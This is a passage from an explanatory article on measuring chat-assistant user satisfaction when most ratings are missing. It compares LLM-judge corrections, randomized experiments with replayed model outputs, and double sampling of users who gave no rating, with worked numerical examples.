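| Method | Synthetic: error, coverage | PRISM: error, coverage | DICES: error, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of human ratings | 0.73, 6% | 1.30, 0% | 0.10, 0% |
| Average of judge ratings | 0.37, 0% | 10.00, 0% | 0.34, 0% |
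| Reweighted human ratings | 0.48, 0% | 25.49, 0% | 0.17, 7% |
| PPI++ | 0.69, 3% | 1.03, 0% | 0.06, 1% |
| Recalibrated version of PPI++ | 0.10, 56% | 0.63, 66% | 0.04, 40% |
| Doubly robust, $\omega$ and $\pi$ separate | 0.07, 85% | 0.68, 82% | 0.05, 32% |
| Doubly robust, ratio estimated directly | 0.03, 100% | 0.46, 93% | 0.02, 86% |

The last method has the smallest error and the best coverage on every dataset, though on DICES its intervals exclude the true value 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Reweighting alone does very badly on PRISM, probably because any error in the weights multiplies ratings of up to 100 points. In the doubly robust estimator, an error in the weights multiplies only the prediction errors.

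Some of these contrasts are less striking than they look. The judge is off by 10 points on PRISM because the researchers made its ratings by adding noise and a shift of a tenth of the scale to the true ratings. The plain human average on PRISM is off by only 1.3 points out of 100, accurate enough for many decisions. Its coverage is zero because its intervals are only about 1.5 points wide. The "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5, so only DICES tests the method on ratings from people.

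On the synthetic data, some of the simpler methods improved as more raters dropped out, because the remaining raters happened to resemble the target population. Two biases can cancel by chance like this, so a good result from a simple method on one dataset is weak evidence that it will work on another.

For DICES, the researchers also tried real language models as raters. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. Coverage was better with GPT-5, and with every model it was clearly better than with recalibrated PPI++.

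Neither model would save many human ratings, however. A correlation of 0.43 means that the judge explains 18% of the variance, so even with a random sample and unlimited judge ratings, 100 human ratings would be at most as informative as about 123 without the judge. For GPT-4o mini, the figure is 106.

The simulated dropout was also mild compared with missing thumbs ratings. Guerdan and colleagues based it on the original studies, in which 6.9% of PRISM's participants gave no ratings and the DICES team excluded 15.4% of its raters for failing attention checks. More than 95% of thumbs ratings are usually missing, so the weights would be far larger and harder to estimate.

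### Dissatisfied users who answer more often

The estimator's first assumption, listed in the paper's appendix, is that ratings are missing at random given the recorded traits of the rater and the content. The experiments vary how many ratings are missing but never deliberately break this assumption.

The estimator also assumes that people with the same recorded traits would rate the same content alike in both populations. This is a strong assumption for a personalized assistant, because a paid rater may match a user's age and education but did not ask the question and may not share circumstances that affect how useful the answer is, such as a knee injury.

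To see what happens when the first assumption fails, suppose half of Policy A's 10,000 users are on desktops and half on phones. On both devices, 5% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied users click a thumb, and the judge has the same approval rates of 89% and 60%.

| | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 200 | 150 |
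| Thumbs-down | 150 | 300 |
| Satisfied, among all users whose reply the judge approved | 86% | 69% |
| Satisfied, among those who also clicked | 66% | 43% |

As in the earlier doubly robust example, the prediction model learns only from people who clicked (the last row), so the weighted correction adds nothing. The estimate is 48%, with a margin of about 3 points, but the true value is 70%.

The company could not detect the problem from the output, because the margin of error covers only sampling error. With 100 times as many users, the estimate would still be 48%, with a margin of 0.3 points.

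A better judge reduces the error but may not remove it. If the judge correctly classified 95% of satisfying replies and 95% of unsatisfying ones, the estimate would be 65%, still wrong by as much as the true difference between policies A and B.

Most other extensions of prediction-powered inference also assume that labels are missing at random. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reviews several that allow some kinds of cases to be labelled by humans more often than others. They all make this assumption, and they differ mainly in whether the analyst must know the labelling probabilities or can estimate them. *Generative Augmented Inference of LLM-generated Data for Market Research* (2026) considers a platform that can survey only an accessible group of people but has recorded traits and AI outputs for all its users. Its doubly robust correction reweights the surveyed group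 by those traits, so it would also miss differences in satisfaction that the traits don't capture.

### Correcting by the judge's error rates

A different correction can survive this kind of selection. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to estimate how often the judge is right about good replies and about bad ones, instead of its average error. If $p$ is the judge's overall approval rate, and $s$ and $f$ are its approval rates for satisfying and unsatisfying replies, as before, the corrected value is

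$$\hat{V} = \frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

For policy A, the judge approves 80.3% of all replies, 89% of those with a thumbs-up and 60% of those with a thumbs-down. The formula gives (80.3 − 60) / (89 − 60) = 70%, which is correct. Selection by satisfaction changes how many dissatisfied users are in the sample, but not how often the judge approves their replies. The judge's verdict is a shadow variable, like the repeated questions earlier.

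The margin is now about 10 points instead of 3, because the formula divides every sampling error by 0.29. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) narrows such margins by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. In its experiments, the restriction helped most when human labels were scarce, but it introduced a small bias.

The formula fails if the judge's error rates differ between people who click and people who don't. Dissatisfied users may be more likely to click when a fault is glaring, and the judge is also more likely to notice one. If the judge approved only 50% of the replies with a thumbs-down but 60% of the other unsatisfying ones, the estimate for policy A would be 77%.

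Careless clicks also cause errors. If users clicked the wrong thumb in 5% of policy A's ratings, the estimate would be 74%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to remove this error when the analyst knows how often people mislabel replies and people's mistakes are independent of the judge's, given the reply's true quality. A company would have to measure the rate of wrong clicks separately, for example by asking some users to confirm their ratings.

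Chen and colleagues also use a judge's readings as a shadow variable, and they allow ratings to be missing not at random. In their test on customer-service dialogues, the midpoints of the estimated ranges had about 41% less error than estimates from older methods for such data. The ranges averaged 0.16 stars wide when the judge answered yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved, and 0.31 stars when it scored the same thing from one to five. An analyst can also combine several judges, and if each meets the exclusion condition, the range is never wider than with any one of them alone.

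This work and that of Guerdan and colleagues suggest opposite ways of prompting the judge. If ratings are missing at random, a judge that imitates the particular rater predicts that person's rating better. But imitation is risky when the judge serves as a shadow variable, because it makes the exclusion condition less plausible. A company therefore needs to form a view about why its ratings are missing before it writes the prompt.

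### Reusing a correction for a new assistant

The company wants to estimate the judge's error rates from policy A's logs and apply them to policy B, the warmer, personalized assistant. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the main risk of sharing a correction between models is that the judge may not be equally accurate on both.

In the earlier example, the judge overrated B's mentions of the user's interests and gave B a score of 80.6%. Using A's error rates, the formula corrects this score to 71%, just above A's 70%. Using B's own error rates, it corrects the score to 65%, which is B's true value.

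*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) tries to remove such biases by adjusting the judge's confidence within many groups of comparisons at once. The method can correct the judge's confidence in any group whose pattern of errors can be recovered from a numerical representation of the comparison. Comparisons that include replies mentioning the user's interests might form such a group, but the calibration data would need to contain enough of them.

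Landesberg and Narayan instead test whether a correction made for one assistant also works for others. They calibrate the judge on a small set of trusted labels for one assistant, then collect a few labels for each new assistant and check whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If they aren't, the analyst must recalibrate or decline to report a value. In their Chatbot Arena experiment, three assistants passed the check and a deliberately unhelpful one failed, with true scores 0.31 lower than predicted. Confidence intervals based on raw judge scores contained the true value in none of 50 runs, compared with about 95% of the time after correction.

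The trusted labels came from GPT-5, which could label any reply the researchers chose. Thumbs ratings would make the check much weaker. In the desktop and phone example, the predictions are right on average among users who clicked, so policy A would pass the check even though its estimate is 22 points too low.

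## Adding a small randomized experiment to the logs

Many chat assistants let users choose among several models, or switch memory on and off. Logs from such an assistant would be biased even if every user rated every reply, because people choose the model they expect to like. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) call this problem *confounded model choice*, meaning that something unrecorded about users affects both which model they pick and how they judge its output. For example, a user who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries higher than other users would.

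The example below uses invented numbers to show how this can affect a comparison. Of 1,000 readers, half like short summaries and half like long ones, and nine in ten choose the model that suits them.

| Share of readers satisfied | Short-summary model | Long-summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who like short summaries | 90% | 60% |
| Readers who like long summaries | 30% | 80% |
| Everyone, if all readers used the model | 60% | 70% |
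| Readers who chose the model | 84% | 78% |

The logs contain only the last row, which puts the worse model ahead. They do give the right value for one policy, letting people choose. That satisfies 81% of readers, more than either model would alone. But the logs can't show what would happen if the company moved everyone to one model. A personalized assistant with optional memory has the same problem, since the people who switch memory on are probably those who expect to benefit from it.

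### Three sources of data

Jin and Syrgkanis combine a large log with two other sources of data. The first is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random and records how satisfied each user was. Companies tend to keep such experiments small because they override people's choice of model. The second is a replay, in which the company runs each candidate model on stored prompts to see what it would write. Replaying is inexpensive, but no user has judged the output.

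In the paper's notation, $X$ is the prompt and any other recorded context, $A$ is the model (not the reply, as earlier), $M$ is the reply, and $Y$ is the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment gives each reply a score, $r^*(x,m)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x, M=m]$, the average outcome among experimental users who sent prompt $x$ and got reply $m$. The paper's main theorem is that the value of model $a$ equals the average score of its replayed replies:

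$$\mu(a)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\text{replay}(X,a)}\big[r^*(X,M)\big]\Big].$$

In the example, short summaries would score 60% in the experiment and long ones 70%. Suppose the experiment also includes a third model, and in the replay it writes short summaries for 20% of articles and long ones for the rest. Its value is then 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68%.

The theorem needs five assumptions:

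1. The experiment assigns models without regard to who the user is.
2. A replayed model writes what it would have written live, and the experiment could have produced any reply that the replay produces.
3. The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and a user would judge the same reply to the same prompt in the same way whether or not they had chosen the model.
4. For a given prompt and model, the user's unrecorded traits have no effect on the reply.
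5. The prompts in the experiment come from the population the company cares about.

The paper's causal diagram adds the condition that a model affects satisfaction only through its replies. This condition would fail if one model were slower than the others, or if users could see a brand name they trusted.

The proof has four steps. First, random assignment gives every model in the experiment the same mix of users, and by the fourth assumption, users' hidden traits don't affect what a model writes in answer to a given prompt. The people who see a particular reply are therefore typical of everyone who sends that prompt, so self-selection doesn't distort the score. Second, by the third assumption, the score would still hold if the company gave the model to everyone. Third, the second assumption lets the analyst average the scores over replayed replies to get the model's value for each prompt.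 Fourth, the fifth assumption lets the analyst average those values over prompts.

This argument does not use the log. Short summaries have an average rating of 84% in the log instead of 60%, and a larger log would give the same 84%.

The replay isn't strictly necessary either. The theorem covers only models in the experiment, and under random assignment the average outcome among each model's users already estimates its value. But the replay makes better use of the ratings, because a rating of one model's reply also helps score similar replies from the others. With 20 models and 100 ratings, each model has only about five of its own.

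### What the log adds

The log can still reduce random error. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of estimating the scores, which differ mainly in how they use the log. For each test article, a method recommends the model with the highest predicted score. *Regret* is how far the recommended model's true score falls short of the best available. The last column shows how much each method's regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting, averaged over 48 settings.

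| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Adds its ratings to the experiment's | Sets how much weight the log gets | 4.8% |
| Log only | Fits the scores | None | 7.9% |
| Corrected log | Fits a first version of the scores | Learns a correction | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | None | Fits the scores | 8.8% |
| Corrected log, pooled | Fits a first version and helps to fit the correction | Helps to fit the correction and sets the log's weight | 24.0% |
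| Log features | Reduces each text to a few features | Fits the scores to those features | 77.6% |

Twenty systems summarized 48 news articles. An LLM judge scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of reader gave these qualities different weights. The researchers then built logs of 2,000 or 20,000 entries in which reader types favoured different systems, and experiments of 20 or 200 entries with random assignment.

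With the larger log, a simple scoring scheme and 20 experimental ratings, average regret was 0.0120 for the pooled method, 0.0123 for the log alone and 0.0140 for the experiment alone. With 200 ratings, the experiment alone reached 0.0118 and the other two did not change. So the log helped only when the experiment was tiny, and even that advantage is uncertain. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 ratings was 0.0140 in the runs with the larger log and 0.0170 in the runs with the smaller one. That difference is presumably noise, and it is larger than the gaps between the methods.

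The log alone did surprisingly well, given that the theorem provides no guarantee against bias when only the log is used. This is probably because the bias was mild. All four types of reader valued the same four qualities, so a clear and accurate summary suited nearly everyone. We can therefore learn little from this benchmark about cases like the one in the first table, where users' tastes conflict.

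A company choosing one assistant for everybody needs each model's average value, not a recommendation for each article, and the methods rank differently when they estimate that average. With the larger log and 100 to 800 experimental ratings, the typical error was lowest for log features, at 0.020, although that method made the worst recommendations. The error was 0.048 for both the log alone and the pooled method, and 0.084 for the experiment alone.

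Adding a doubly robust correction from the experiment reduced the log-only error to 0.039 but raised the experiment-only error to 0.161. With 20 models, each rating gets a weight of 20 in the correction for its own model, so a few unusual ratings can badly distort the estimate. The correction helped more in a simulation with strong self-selection, a deliberately crude scoring model and 3,200 experimental ratings, where it cut the error from 0.066 to 0.015.

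The second benchmark used stored patches that coding agents had written for real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems. The outcome combined whether a patch fixed the bug with its size, its focus and how localized its changes were. When fixing the bug got no weight in the outcome, the log-features method had the lowest regret, 0.004 below the log-only and pooled methods. When fixing the bug got full weight, its regret was 0.042 above the better of those two. The method's features explained 35% of the variation in the first outcome and 8% in the second. Features learned from an assistant's thumbs ratings could similarly capture tone well but not whether the advice was right.

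Both benchmarks use real model outputs but invented patterns of choice, and neither involves live users. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any launch decision with a live randomized test.

### Memory and long conversations

The fourth assumption restricts the theorem to single replies from systems whose inputs are all recorded. An assistant with memory can meet this condition if the company saves a copy of the memory with each prompt. Otherwise, the replay can produce a wrong result even when the experiment assigned versions properly.

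Suppose half of an assistant's users are regulars with stored memories and half are newcomers. Regulars are satisfied 80% of the time and newcomers 60%, whichever version they get, so both versions have a value of 70%. But only regulars can receive replies that mention a stored detail, so those replies have an 80% satisfaction rate, while all other replies average 67%. The personalized version mentions a detail in half of its replies, so the replay estimates its value at 73%, compared with 67% for the plain version.

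Comparing the two randomly assigned groups directly would give the correct 70% for both. A company should therefore check its replay estimates against this simpler comparison, even though it is noisier. Recording which users have memories would also fix the error here. Recording the full contents of each memory is safer, but it makes almost every context unique, so the scores depend more on how well a model generalizes from one user to another.

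If the old assistant had no memory, there are no stored memories to replay. The company could build some from old conversations, but people might have told the assistant different things if they had known it would remember.

Long conversations cause a further problem because users wrote every prompt after the first in reply to the old assistant. If the old assistant misunderstood a question, the next stored prompt may be a complaint, which makes no sense as a reply to a new assistant that understood the question. Like the health coach study, a replay can evaluate single turns within old conversations, but not the conversations the new assistant would have had.

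The method also requires an outcome for every user in the experiment, or at least for a representative sample. Voluntary ratings don't provide that, even when the company assigns models at random, as Meta and OpenAI did in their live tests. But the company can also randomize whom it asks for feedback.

### Asking a random sample of silent users

Of the 10,000 users of policy A, the hypothetical assistant from earlier, 800 clicked a thumb, and 44% of the clicks were thumbs-up. Suppose the company picks 400 of the 9,200 silent users at random and asks whether the reply satisfied them. If all 400 answer and 72% say yes, the estimate is

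$$\hat{V}=0.08\times 44\%+0.92\times 72\%\approx 70\%,$$

with a margin of error of about 4 points. This is policy A's true value, and the calculation needs no theory of why people stayed silent. Each answer stands for 23 silent users, a weight that the company knows exactly because it drew the sample itself.

Nearly all the precision comes from the 400 answers. Asking 400 users drawn from all 10,000, and ignoring the thumbs ratings, would have given a margin of 4.5 points. The company could also use the answers to correct an LLM judge, but a judge with the approval rates used earlier would narrow the margin only slightly, to about 3.8 points.

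Comparing policies A and B requires more answers. The company would need about 1,100 from silent users of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the true five-point gap.

Statisticians call this design *double sampling*. Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, trace it to a 1938 paper by Neyman. Hansen and Hurwitz (1946) introduced its use for people who don't respond, in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys*. Many people ignored cheap postal questionnaires, while interviewers got nearly complete answers at a much higher cost. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed posting more questionnaires than they expected back, then interviewing a sample of the people who hadn't replied, and they worked out how to divide a budget between the two steps.

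The method is still in use. Mather, Boulet and Brennan (2024), in *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, describe two rounds of the Canadian Social Survey that limited telephone follow-up to a random subsample. For health records, *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) suggests phoning some of the patients with missing outcomes or reading their charts. Reading a chat log is a poorer substitute for asking the user, since the transcript may not show what they thought.

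### People who refuse again

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up would answer, but real surveys fall short of that even with professional interviewers. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) reports that two large American surveys got answers from about 40% of the people they followed up. The US Census Bureau did much better by sending staff to people's homes, and reached an overall weighted response rate of 95.9%. A chat assistant's pop-up would probably get a lower response rate than any of these surveys.

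If only 160 of the 400 silent users answer, and 72% of them are satisfied, the other 240 could all be satisfied or all dissatisfied. Policy A's value could then be anywhere from 30% to 85%. Without a follow-up, the range is 3.5% to 95.5%, so this is narrower but still too wide to be useful. Asking 4,000 people instead of 400 would not narrow the range if 60% still didn't answer. If 90% answered and the same share were satisfied, the range would shrink to between 63% and 72%. A company should therefore ask fewer people and try harder to get an answer from each one.

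Coppock and colleagues did this in an online experiment about news articles on political polarization. Of 1,980 participants, 536 did not complete the second survey. The researchers picked 100 of them at random and offered $4 instead of the original $1, and 72 answered. On a scale from 0 to 6, the worst-case range for the article's effect shrank from 3.25 points wide to 0.91. The narrower range still included zero, so the follow-up did not settle whether the article had any effect.

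The company could instead assume that people who refuse twice resemble those who answer the second request. With 160 answers, this gives 70% again, with a margin of about 6 points. This assumption is weaker than assuming that all silent users resemble those who clicked, but it may still be wrong, because people who are hard to reach often differ from the rest. In the 2004 General Social Survey, Smith found that people interviewed in the follow-up were more likely to have a degree, a full-time job and a high income than those in the first round.

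The way a company delivers the request also affects who sees it. If the request appears the next time someone opens the assistant, it never reaches people who have stopped using it. An email could reach some of them.

### Whether asking changes the answer

Double sampling also assumes that people would give the same answer in the follow-up as in the first round, an assumption Coppock and colleagues call *outcome stability*. They warn that a different survey format, a payment or a long delay can violate it. A user asked a week later may have discovered that the advice was wrong. That answer measures later benefit, so the company shouldn't average it with immediate thumbs ratings.

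*In search of negative customer feedback* (Ofir and Simonson, 2001) found that people who expected to evaluate a service rated it less favourably. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble*, one of the studies involved 100 customers of a software-service centre, and those told in advance gave an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for those given no warning. Further studies suggested that the warned customers were not just being more accurate. A company should therefore ask for ratings without notice, and not so often that users come to expect it. When it compares two assistants, a similar drop in ratings for both would leave their order unchanged.

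Payment can affect both who answers and what they say. Fradkin and Holtz (2022) analyse an Airbnb experiment on 654,868 listings in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* Guests who had not written a review about eight or nine days after checkout got an email reminder, which also offered a $25 coupon for a random half of the listings. The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. If the coupon did not change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway, the extra reviewers gave about 4.3 stars on average.

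That suggests the more reluctant reviewers were less satisfied. Paid reviews also came from worse stays than unpaid reviews with the same number of stars, so the difference in satisfaction was probably larger than the difference in ratings. Of the guests who were offered a coupon, 63% still didn't write a review.

Varying the payment at random can help detect this kind of selection. If a larger reward brings in more answers and the average answer changes, the people who respond only for the larger reward probably differ from those who would respond for less. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on a labour-market survey that they could check against official records for the whole population. Participants and non-participants differed widely, and a model based on the random incentives came closer to the truth than other corrections. The inference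 is sound only if rewards change who answers and not what they say, and the Airbnb results cast doubt on that.

A company could test for such changes by also sending the request, with and without a reward, to a random sample of the 800 users who had already clicked, then comparing their answers with their clicks. Close agreement would suggest that such changes are small among people who react unprompted. It would be weaker evidence about the silent users, who left no clicks to compare.
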